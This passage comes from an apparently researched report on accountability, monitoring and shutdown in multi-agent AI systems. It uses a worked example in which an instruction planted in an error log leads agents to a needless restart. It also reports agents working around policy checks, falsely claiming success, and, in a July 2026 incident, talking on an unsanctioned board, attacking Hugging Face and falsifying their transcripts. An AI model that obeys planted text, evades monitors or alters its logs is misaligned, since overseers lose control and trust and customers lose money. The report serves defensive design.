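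Of these mechanisms, only SentinelAgent's comparison of each subtask with the original goal is designed to judge intent. When Patil reworded malicious subtasks to sound harmless, it caught 13% of them. Patil argues that no fixed rule could reliably catch such subtasks, because the same sentence can describe an honest task or a dishonest one. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" might mean community support or a sale of data to insurers. The specialist's sentence about stalled connections has the same problem, because it would read the same if it were true.

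Permissions that are harmless separately can also together allow something the shop never intended. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine data from several permitted sources and infer what none of them shows alone. A specialist allowed to read response times, request counts and deployment dates could probably estimate how each new release affects the shop's sales. Checking each token separately would not reveal this risk.

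Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the method to the risk. An agent can carry a narrow token for low-risk reading, the receiving server should check both the user and the agent for medium-risk work, and a person should approve payments, deletions and deployments again when they are about to happen. For the restart, the shop could do something even simpler and give the specialist no token. The orchestrator already has the right to restart the payment service, so the specialist needs to send only its advice. But the orchestrator's credential would also work for a needless restart, so the engineer still has to check the advice before she approves it.

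## Keeping records that show who was responsible

Suppose the engineer approves the needless restart, the orchestrator carries it out with its own credential, and customers lose the payments they were making. The shop has to explain the loss and decide whether to claim against the specialist. Every credential was valid, so the access checks don't show what went wrong. The evidence is spread across the shop, the specialist and the third company whose agent analysed the logs.

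### Action, cause and responsibility

The records have to show which agent acted, what caused it to act, and who is responsible for the result. Here the orchestrator acted by calling the deployment tool. The cause was a sentence planted in the shop's error log, which influenced the log-analysis agent and then the specialist. Responsibility for the lost payments depends on contracts and the law, and technical records can only supply evidence.

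Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to separate the first two matters. The delegation graph shows who held authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph shows where content came from and where it went. For the restart, the delegation graph runs from the engineer to the orchestrator to the deployment server, and neither the specialist nor the attacker appears in it. Only the provenance graph leads back to the error log. A company that recorded only permissions would see that the restart was properly approved, but would not see the advice that led to it.

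The same problem affects consumers. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

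### How complete logs can leave the chain missing

Each company in the checkout example could log everything its own software did, and the shop might still be unable to reconstruct the incident.

| Log | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's orchestrator | The engineer's request, the specialist's diagnosis, her approval and the restart call | Where the diagnosis came from |
| Specialist | The shop's task, a task for the log-analysis agent, and both answers | A link between the two tasks |
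| Log-analysis company | The specialist's request, the log entries it read and its answer | Which customer the work was for |
| Deployment server | One restart, with the orchestrator's credential | The advice that led to it |

The specialist may be working for twenty customers at once. Its log then contains twenty incoming tasks and perhaps thirty outgoing ones, each with its own identifier. An investigator can try to match them by time, but could easily confuse two customers with slow checkouts on the same afternoon. A2A's identifiers don't solve this, because a task identifier covers the work at one agent and the specialist's request to the third company creates a new task.

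### What each record should contain

Both sides of a handover should write a record, so that each can check the other's. The table shows what the specialist might record when it asks the third company for help.

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The specialist, by its verified identity | Shows who made the request |
| Callee | The log-analysis agent | Shows who received it |
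| Task | The identifier of the new A2A task | Leads to the messages and artifacts |
| Trace identifier | The one that the shop's orchestrator created | Joins the record to the whole incident |
| Parent step | The specialist's receipt of the shop's task | Shows which request led to this one |
| Credential | An identifier for the token, never the token itself | Shows which authority the caller used |
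| Content fingerprint | A hash of the exact message | Reveals any later change to the text |
| Time | 14:07:12, with the time zone | Puts the steps in order |
| Outcome | Accepted, refused, failed or completed | Separates attempts from results |

Each refused request and each retry needs its own record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. A log of only the final email would not show that the agent might have been working around the check.

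A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the shop allows restarts only if the settings stay the same, and the deployment server doesn't record the settings, an auditor cannot determine whether a restart complied. Nian and colleagues give such cases a third verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation. The shop can avoid this by listing its rules first and checking that the records include the fields each rule needs.

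The log should also record the engineer's approval and what she saw when she gave it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record: interactions with people, actions, delegations, and changes in authorization. An investigator could use the last type to work out which permissions were in force at 14:30, even if someone revoked them at 14:35.

### How trace identifiers join the records

Engineers already use trace identifiers to follow a request through the many programs that make up a large website. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, from the main standards body for the web. In the checkout example it would work as follows:

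1. The orchestrator creates a random trace identifier for the incident and an identifier for its own step, and sends both with the task.
2. The specialist keeps the trace identifier, records the orchestrator's step as the parent, and creates an identifier for its own step.
3. When the specialist calls the third company, it sends the same trace identifier with its own step as the new parent.
4. The orchestrator sends the trace identifier to the deployment server with the restart call.
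5. An investigator collects every record with that trace identifier and uses the parent steps to arrange them as a tree.

MCP's July 2026 revision standardizes the names of the request fields that carry this information, so software from different vendors can connect a tool call to the work that led to it. A2A usually runs over ordinary web connections, which can carry the same identifiers in a header. Neither method works if an agent in the middle fails to pass the identifiers on.

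The trace identifier is only a string of characters that any recipient can send anywhere. An agent can drop it, start a new trace, or copy an identifier from another customer's work so that its actions appear in the wrong incident. If the specialist signs the whole record, including the trace identifier, the parent step and the fingerprint, the shop can prove what the specialist reported, even if the specialist later gives a different account.

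Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only storage, a chain of hashes in which each entry depends on the one before, and digital signatures. However, a company that controls its own hash chain can change an old entry, recompute everything after it, and sign the new version with its own key. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a copy or a fingerprint of the records from before the change. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a transparency log, which would issue a receipt for each record. They also suggest that each agent could send its records to the other agent in the exchange, which needs no outside service but requires more trust in the companies involved.

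A signature can't force a company to create a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. The shop can reduce the first problem by requiring a signed receipt from the specialist before sending any data, and comparing that receipt with the specialist's final report.

A complete tree still shows only the order of events. The restart followed the diagnosis, but that doesn't prove the planted sentence caused it. The orchestrator could also record fingerprints of everything in its model's context when the model chose the restart, which would narrow the possible causes. An engineer could then rerun the decision without the suspicious entry. She would need many repetitions because a model's answers can vary between runs. Even then, the result would be evidence of influence, not proof.

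### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of responsibility records. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chains the auditor recovers. The table shows both measures for an invented case in which the companies pool their logs but have no shared identifier. In the table, a chain's length is the number of people and agents in it.

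| Action | True chain | Length | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator sends the task | Engineer, orchestrator | 2 | 2 |
| The specialist reads the metrics | Engineer, orchestrator, specialist | 3 | 1 |
| The log-analysis agent reads the error log | Engineer, orchestrator, specialist, log-analysis agent | 4 | 2 |
| The orchestrator restarts the service | Engineer, orchestrator | 2 | 2 |

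The auditor recovers two of the four chains in full, so completeness is 50%. The average recovered depth is (2 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.75, compared with a true average of 2.75. The comparison is needed because recovered depth can also be low when the chains themselves are short. The shop knows the true chains only in a test, so it should measure completeness and depth in a staged incident before it needs the records for a real one.

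*Auditable Agents* reports no values for either measure. Its results concern related matters and all come from tools that its authors built. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. This suggests that the projects would produce unreliable records, but the scan did not examine the records.

The second result, which is more useful to someone building a system, comes from Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Overhead is therefore a weak excuse for keeping no records within one company. But Aegis records only the agent that made the call and part of the chain above it, and the shop needs the missing part from the specialist.

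Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method adds a hidden statistical signal to each agent's text as the model writes it. In teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent's name removed, they report attribution of 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal has to be in the text from the start, so it would help the shop only if the specialist and the third company had agreed to use it. It also can't identify who pressed the restart button, because a restart leaves no text to analyse.

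### The proposed IETF work on auditing

A common format would let the shop combine its records with a stranger's without first agreeing on every field. On 19 May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT for this purpose. Their draft charter covers an architecture, data formats for the records, additions to protocols such as OAuth, and advice on running such a system. It leaves auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

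Kühlewind (2026) argues in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that new work is needed because existing logs, tracing systems and authorization frameworks each capture one part of what happened. No shared method connects what the user wanted with the delegations, the permissions and the final action across companies. For example, OAuth's nested "act" fields can record who passed on authority but not what the engineer asked for.

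On 6 July, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for an exploratory session. A revised architecture followed on 7 September, and the session took place at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside 40 minutes for the charter and open discussion, and excluded presentations of specific solutions. Such a session tests whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group, so it comes well before any standard.

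The architecture is still an individual draft and its field names are placeholders, but a company that needs records now can rename the fields later. It should use W3C Trace Context and the fields listed above, and write them into its contracts, because it can't recover information it never recorded.

### An attempt to divide responsibility by formula

Once the chain is known, it is tempting to calculate each agent's share of the blame. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for this. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1. At 0, the receiving agent only gives advice and someone else decides. At 1, it acts without any review. The accountability weight of agent j in a chain of k agents is

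wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. Each agent thus receives a share of the decision, passes part of it on, and answers for the rest.

Suppose the orchestrator hands work to the specialist with a degree of 0.9, the specialist to the log-analysis agent with 0.8, and that agent to a helper with 0.5.

| Agent | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
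| Specialist | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Log-analysis agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| Helper | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 0.90 |

Sun's paper has a lemma that the weights always add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.90. The proof mistakenly gives the sum as 1, when the intermediate products cancel and leave α₁, the first delegation degree. The missing 0.10 is the share that the orchestrator kept for itself. Adding a weight for the originator, w₀ = 1 − α₁, makes the total 1.

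Without this correction, the agent that started the chain has no weight, so an auditor who relied on the published formula would leave out the shop. The lemma would hold only if the originator had handed over the whole decision.

A deeper problem is that the corrected weights depend only on how much discretion each agent had, not on how it used it. If the log-analysis agent reported accurately and the specialist invented the diagnosis, the specialist would still get half the log-analysis agent's weight. An operator could also reduce its own share by delegating more. If the second handover had a degree of 1, the specialist's weight would fall to zero, even if it had chosen an obviously incompetent supplier. Sun reports no experiments yet, and it is unclear how anyone would measure whether a handover's degree was 0.8 or 0.6. The weights might help a company decide which agents to supervise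 most closely, but they are a poor basis for dividing a loss.

### Why causal share is not legal fault

Courts don't divide liability by counting causes. The restart would not have happened if the monitoring server hadn't returned the planted log entry, but the server worked correctly. A manager who had switched off a confirmation step months earlier might not appear in the trace and still be at fault. Several parties can also each be liable for the whole loss, so their shares can total more than 100%.

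Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically, and deployers must assign people to oversee the systems. Both must retain the logs they control for at least six months. These duties take effect in stages, so a company has to check which already apply.

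An agent that diagnoses a slow checkout probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even if it were, the duty covers only the logs each company controls, so all the companies could comply without recording the chain between them. The Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and doesn't determine who compensates the shop's customers. A person who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

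Contracts probably matter most between businesses. The shop and the specialist can agree who bears the cost of bad advice, up to what limit, and whether the specialist is responsible for its subcontractors. The shop has no contract with the log-analysis company, so it can demand that company's records only through the specialist. The agreement should therefore require the specialist to impose the same record-keeping duties on anyone it hires. Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for this kind of arrangement, in which several organisations work under agreed rules.

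Without a suitable contract, someone who suffers a loss may claim negligence. The claimant generally has to show that the other party owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable loss. The rules vary by country, and many courts limit such claims when the loss is purely financial. A company usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

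This means customers will probably claim against the shop first, and the shop will then need evidence to recover the money from the specialist. Records of what the specialist reported, what the engineer saw, and what a careful operator would have checked are likely to matter more than a calculated weight.

A current case also concerns reasonable precautions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this. If the state wins on that argument, it may not matter which agent took which step, because the alleged fault is in how the company built and tested the system. Records of earlier warnings and decisions by staff could then matter more than the agents' own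 logs.

### Payment mandates as recorded consent

Disputes over consent are easier to settle if the system records consent when the user gives it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records consent to purchases in mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. In the original design, a user who is present sees the final basket and price, signed by the merchant, and signs a cart mandate for that purchase. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

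A cart mandate would probably have prevented the dispute over the flight, because the user would have had to sign for a business-class ticket. An intent mandate is weaker. If it specified only "a cheap flight", the agent would still have to interpret "cheap", and the signature would not show whose interpretation was right.

The shop could use the same idea for restarts. The engineer would sign a record of the action, service, settings and a fingerprint of the evidence on her screen. In the needless restart, that record would prove that she had agreed and that she had seen only the specialist's figures. It would not show that the figures were correct, but it would make it hard for the specialist to claim later that it had warned her about the busy hour.

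### What full records cost in privacy

Records detailed enough to settle a dispute can also reveal customers' names, employees' decisions, trade secrets and everything a user asked an agent to do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. If every request includes the engineer's name, the log-analysis company will learn who deals with the shop's failures and how often they happen.

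Records still carry some risk after the content is removed. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace identifier reveals that a larger job exists, the chain reveals who took part, and the parent steps reveal how the work is organised. A supplier could use this to profile its customers. Even a transparency log that holds only fingerprints shows that something happened at a certain time. Fingerprints of short texts are also easy to reverse, since anyone can compute the hash of "approved" and compare it. Adding a secret random value to each text before hashing prevents this.

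Companies can avoid some of the exposure by storing messages separately from the records, keeping them for a shorter time, and encrypting sensitive fields so that only an appointed auditor can read them. Nian and colleagues recommend similar measures but acknowledge that they have not shown which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. This need for detail conflicts with data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep no more personal data than necessary.

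Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless identifier when a request passes from one company to another. The shop would keep the table linking this identifier to the engineer and the orchestrator, and the specialist would see only that the request came from someone at the shop. An investigator could still recover the full chain, but only with the shop's cooperation and only while the shop keeps the table.

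## Monitoring agent traffic and stopping a chain

People can use records to explain an incident afterwards, but to limit the damage while it is happening, someone has to notice it and stop agents that may belong to several companies. Suppose the specialist in the checkout investigation starts asking the shop's orchestrator for customers' order histories, which have nothing to do with slow payments. Whether an observer could notice these requests depends on where they are monitoring the traffic.

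### What each party can observe

| Observer | What it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which runs the orchestrator | Everything its agent reads, its tool calls, and both sides of its A2A messages | What the specialist does with a message |
| A gateway | Traffic that passes through it, if it can decrypt the content | The agent's context, and traffic that takes another route |
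| The specialist's operator | Its own agent's tool calls, and requests from all its customers | Where a request began, and what the customer does with the answer |
| A registry | Agent Cards, changes to them, and perhaps who looks them up | Tasks and messages |

An agent's own operator can observe the most. If it also runs the language model, it can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The specialist's operator may notice the same odd sentence in error logs from several customers. A registry could show that the addresses on dozens of cards changed overnight, but Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry.

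Splitting monitoring between teams can hide a pattern. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an invented company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups, each with its own monitoring system. Each group may look normal to its own team while the combined behaviour of all 45 agents shows a problem. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes an observer for conversations shared by many agents. The observer could detect patterns that exchanges between pairs of agents don't reveal. A2A exchanges are mostly between pairs, so the shop and the specialist would have to agree to share their alerts to detect such patterns.

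### What standard formats make easier

A shared format lets a company read every partner's traffic with the same software, compare the logs, and set a policy once at the gateway instead of separately in each agent. MCP suits this well because a gateway can read the tool's name in the request's header and apply that tool's rule. The gateway can also hold a call for approval or limit how often an agent uses the tool. A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server to reject a request whose header names a harmless tool but whose body names a dangerous one, so engineers should test that case.

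A2A messages have no such field, so a gateway has to infer whether "Please get the checkout working again" is a request for advice or for a restart. Gateways usually do this with another language model, which an attacker's text could also mislead.

Even reading the messages requires more than one parser. A2A 1.0 has three bindings, or ways of sending the same operations, and a request to cancel a task looks different in each. Ghumare also points out that the state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING" in version 1.0. A dashboard that searches for only one of these names will miss every active task at agents that use the other.

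A job that crosses an A2A connection, an MCP gateway and several tools leaves separate logs at each layer. Trace identifiers can link these logs, and Ghumare advises developers to label their traces with A2A's task and context identifiers from the start. MCP's July revision deprecated the protocol's own logging feature. Jaiswal's migration guide, *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), recommends replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does.

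### How much protection an MCP gateway adds

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways of two designs. A flattened gateway gives the model the full list of tools at the start, while a hierarchical gateway gives it a few search tools to find others as needed. The study used 150 ordinary tasks and 300 attacks in customer management, finance and travel. Half of the attacks were indirect, meaning the harmful instruction was in a tool's description or in the data that a tool returned.

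With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time behind flattened gateways and 30.9% behind hierarchical ones. Agents completed about the same share of ordinary tasks with both, 87.2% and 85.1%. The weaker GPT-5.1 struggled with the search step, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 75.3% behind flattened gateways to 47.5% behind hierarchical ones. Some of its apparent resistance to attacks was therefore a failure to act. Each test was run only once, so small differences between individual products mean little.

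Nearly all of the security gain was against attacks hidden in tool descriptions, because a model that searches for tools reads fewer descriptions. The two designs did about equally well against instructions in returned data, such as the sentence planted in the shop's error log, so changing the gateway design is unlikely to stop that attack.

### Encryption and inspection

Network sensors can't read the contents of an encrypted message unless it is decrypted first. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, measured what a company's sensors can learn from simulated MCP traffic. With normal encryption, the sensors recorded only the opening of each connection, the addresses and ports, and the size and timing of the traffic. When a proxy decrypted the traffic, they could also read method names, terminal commands, database queries and file paths. MCP's new headers also can't be read without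 decryption, because the connection encrypts them along with the request's body.

A company that decrypts agent traffic also has to write its own detection rules for it. Sohail ran a standard set of 44,236 rules on simulated MCP traffic, and they produced no useful alerts with or without decryption. That was correct in this test, because the traffic represented legitimate use. But the rules are written to detect known malware, and none of them match MCP's structure, so an unauthorised tool call would probably go undetected.

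A gateway that decrypts everything is also a valuable target because it holds readable copies of customer data and credentials. An intruder there could read or change messages between many agents. End-to-end encryption prevents this by letting only the receiving agent decrypt a message, but it also prevents the gateway from finding a planted instruction. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that ANP's end-to-end messaging secures the connection but not the content of the conversation.

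The shop can reasonably decrypt traffic at a gateway it runs itself. If a third party runs the gateway, the shop should probably encrypt sensitive messages end to end and inspect them on its own side, before the orchestrator's model reads them. The outside gateway can still limit who contacts whom and how much they send. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends measuring request rates, error rates and how long tasks take, which doesn't require reading the messages. If a diagnosis normally involves two megabytes of data and suddenly involves two hundred, the change deserves attention even if nobody at the gateway can read the data.

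Opaque execution involves a similar trade-off. The shop could monitor the specialist much better with a live log of its tool calls, but that log would reveal how the specialist works and might expose other customers' information. A more realistic contract would have the specialist monitor its own agent and report certain events, such as an attempt to send the shop's data to a new company, within a fixed time. The shop would depend on the specialist's honesty and the quality of its monitoring.

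### Why most alarms may be false

Hostile messages are probably rare, so even a good detector is frustrating to use. If a gateway handles a million messages a day and 10 are hostile, a detector that catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day while catching 9 or 10 hostile messages.

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

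Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, reviewing every alarm takes about 84 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people. The reviewers would soon learn that almost every alarm is false, and might start to dismiss them without looking. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000.

Measured detectors are much less accurate than this imaginary one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUROC of 0.879. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of runs were attacks, the detector produced 12.2 false alarms for each true one. The study calculated that at an attack rate of 0.1%, which is still a hundred times the rate in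 the illustrative example, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real, or about 250 false alarms for each true one.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the harmless test cases. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the detector's alarms were real when the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all difficult cases. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the attack rate and the kind of harmless traffic used in the test. The shop should measure false alarms on its own traffic before it buys a detector.

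### Ways to get more useful alarms

The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to three ways of monitoring. The numbers of chains and high-consequence messages are also illustrative.

| What the detector judges | Number per day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1,000,000, of which 10 are hostile | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
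| Whole chains of 20 messages | 50,000, of which 10 are hostile | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Only messages that could trigger a serious action | 10,000, of which 8 are hostile | 7.6 | 10 | 43% |

Judging whole chains helps only if the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to each chain. If the gateway flags a chain whenever any of its 20 messages triggers an alarm, it will flag about 2% of harmless chains, and the shop will again get nearly 1,000 false alarms. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found this effect when testing ways to catch an agent as it leaks information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. A company that halts the whole job after any flag therefore has to set its threshold based on the false-alarm rate per job. The study also tested a stricter rule that halts an agent only if a probe and a second detector both flag the same call.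 In theory this removes most false alarms, but the benefit shrinks if both detectors make the same mistakes.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) offers encouraging evidence for reviewing complete runs. It tested ways to detect runs in which an agent falsely reported success. A simple detector based on word statistics caught 72% of these failures by flagging the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. The best language-model judge caught only 13% when it flagged the same number. Half of the simple detector's flags were false alarms, which is tolerable for a person deciding what to review first. But these figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, roughly 7,000 times the rate of hostile messages in the example above, so they are weak evidence that the method would catch rare attacks. The method also needs the full record of a run, and opaque execution hides the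 specialist's part of it.

Checking only serious actions gives the best ratio in the table, but the detector never examines the other two hostile messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions because attacks should make up a larger share of them. It supports this with a worked example of 100,000 interactions, in which a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interruptions are justified. If only 0.1% were attacks, that share would fall to about 8%. For the shop, restarts, payments and exports of customer data are obvious actions to check first.

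Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to find rare attacks. A sample of 1,000 messages from the example would have about a 1% chance of containing a hostile message. Sampling is still useful for measuring how often the detector flags harmless traffic and for finding common problems that nobody thought to write a rule for.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the alarm threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. In its tests, a detector that flagged 10% of normal runs caught 63% of failures. Only a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% of runs failed. The detector became less accurate after the agent changed, but recovered once the researchers gave it new examples of normal behaviour. The shop should therefore recalibrate its detector after updating the orchestrator, and watch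 for a sudden rise in alarms, which might mean the specialist has updated its agent.

I would first review the few actions that could do serious harm, then use the remaining review time for whole chains that cross a separate threshold.

### The July 2026 message board

These measures all assume that agents use monitored channels. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it had meant to isolate from one another. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they sent about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts.

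Monitoring a protocol covers only the traffic that uses it. An A2A gateway could have worked as intended and still recorded none of those messages. A gateway log showing little or no traffic is therefore weak evidence that agents aren't communicating, especially if they can reach shared storage or the open internet.

The incident took place in a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents would do this. The precautions are still useful. A company should limit outbound traffic from its agents in the same way as traffic from its MCP servers, and send logs to a system where the agents can't change them. It can also look for results that the recorded messages don't explain, such as two supposedly separate agents producing the same unusual file.

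### Cancelling a task

When the shop decides to stop the specialist, the gentlest method is to cancel the task. The orchestrator sends a cancel request with the task's identifier, and the specialist returns the task in its updated state. According to the A2A Protocol specification, this may fail if, for example, the task has already ended or the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. The orchestrator should treat the cancellation as successful only if the returned state is CANCELED. A "not found" error is ambiguous because A2A uses it both for tasks that don't exist and for tasks that the caller may not access.

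Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel operation, says that if an agent supports cancellation, clients should expect no more updates after cancelling a task. But a lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped, and cancelling a task doesn't undo a restart that has already happened. Cancellation in MCP's Tasks extension has a similar limit. Jaiswal describes it as cooperative, meaning that the server honours the request when it can.

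The shop may also have lost track of what is running. A2A 1.0 lets a client list its tasks at an agent, up to 100 per page, and filter them by conversation or state. An engineer can list everything in the checkout conversation and cancel each unfinished task, including paused ones. The list shows only the tasks at that agent that the shop's login has permission to see. It doesn't include the specialist's request to the log-analysis company, so the shop's contract should require the specialist to cancel any work it has delegated and report the outcome.

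### Withdrawing credentials

Revoking a credential doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but it may take effect late. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check whether the issuer has revoked it, so a revoked token keeps working at those services until it expires.

Suppose an agent makes one call every two seconds, and the shop revokes its token just after issuing it. The agent can make another 1,800 calls with a 60-minute token, or 150 with a 5-minute token. If the shop revokes the token at a random moment, the agent can make half as many on average. Short-lived tokens limit the damage, but the agent has to renew them twelve times as often, and it stops working if the login service is down for more than a few minutes.

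For a restart or a payment, 150 further calls are still far too many. The server that performs such actions should check at every call whether the permission is still valid. This adds a short delay and another system that can fail, which is acceptable for a few dangerous tools but perhaps not for every database query. The shop also has to disable the agent's account or its right to renew tokens, or the agent will get a new token. The shop can't revoke the specialist's own credentials at a third company.

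If someone steals the orchestrator's credential and uses it to open a stream of updates on the specialist's task, the specialist may keep sending the thief updates even after revoking the credential. A2A requires a stream to close when the task ends, but Lotfi and colleagues found no rule that closes it when the client loses access. Notification addresses have a similar problem, because A2A keeps them registered until the task is complete or someone deletes them. The specialist's software should therefore close every stream and delete every notification address that belongs to a revoked login.

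### Deadlines and circular delegation

A2A sets no time limit on a paused task, so an engineer might find the specialist's question a week later and approve a restart that made sense only during the original incident. The shop should give every pause a deadline, cancel the task when it passes, and require a new request after that.

Deadlines work best if they get shorter along the chain. The orchestrator might wait 30 minutes for the specialist, which waits 20 minutes for the log-analysis agent, which waits 10 minutes for its own helper. A failure at the far end then comes back as an error while the agents above it still have time to respond. If the order were reversed, the orchestrator would time out first and the other agents would keep working on a result it would no longer use.

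Circular delegation is harder to notice. The specialist might ask the log-analysis agent for help, and that agent might ask the shop's orchestrator for missing logs. If the orchestrator won't answer until it has the specialist's diagnosis, all three wait for one another. Each task looks like an ordinary one in progress, and because each has a different identifier, no agent can recognise the loop from identifiers alone.

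A limit on the number of hops stops loops in which agents keep passing work around. Deadlines also end loops in which agents are only waiting for each other. A shared trace identifier can help an agent recognise its own job when the job comes back, but the agent shouldn't refuse every such request, because the log-analysis agent may have a good reason to ask the shop a question.

### Isolating an agent

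| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Work on that task, if the agent complies | Tasks at other agents |
| Withdraw credentials | New logins and token renewals | Calls with unexpired tokens, and open streams |
| Block the agent at the gateway | Messages and tool calls through the gateway | Traffic by any other route |
| Shut the agent down | Everything it does itself | Work that it has already delegated |

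Isolation means cutting an agent off from other agents and from its tools. The shop can fully isolate its own orchestrator, but it can only close its connection to the specialist.

A single alarm should trigger a reversible response that causes little disruption, such as holding one restart for a few minutes. At the alarm rates in the illustrative example, automatically isolating an agent after every alarm would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day. Automatic isolation is still useful because people may react too slowly. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of multi-agent systems. The shop can save automatic isolation for events that should never happen, such as an agent trying to alter its own logs.

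The order of the steps matters because cancelling a task requires a working login. If the shop first disables the only account that can access its tasks at the specialist, it will no longer be able to cancel them. It should agree on a separate emergency login with the specialist in advance, and keep that login away from the orchestrator. The shop can then proceed as follows:

1. Block the dangerous actions, such as restarts and data exports, at the shop's own servers.
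2. Cut the suspect agent's network access, including routes that don't pass through the gateway.
3. Disable its account, revoke its tokens and close its open streams.
4. Use the emergency login to list and cancel the remaining tasks, and record each result.
5. Ask the specialist to confirm in writing what it has stopped, including work at other companies.
6. Copy the agent's memory and logs before restarting it, since injected instructions may still be in them.

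The shop should rehearse stopping a chain with test agents. An engineer can start a chain of three agents that make harmless calls, give the order to stop, and record when the last call arrives at each server. If calls continue for most of an hour, a long-lived token is the likely cause. If they never stop, an agent has a credential or a route that is missing from the shop's list.

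## Deciding how far to open a system to outside agents

A company that can check, limit and stop agents must still decide which ones may connect. Its options depend mostly on whether both sides answer to a common authority. In an August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

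### Three tiers of governance

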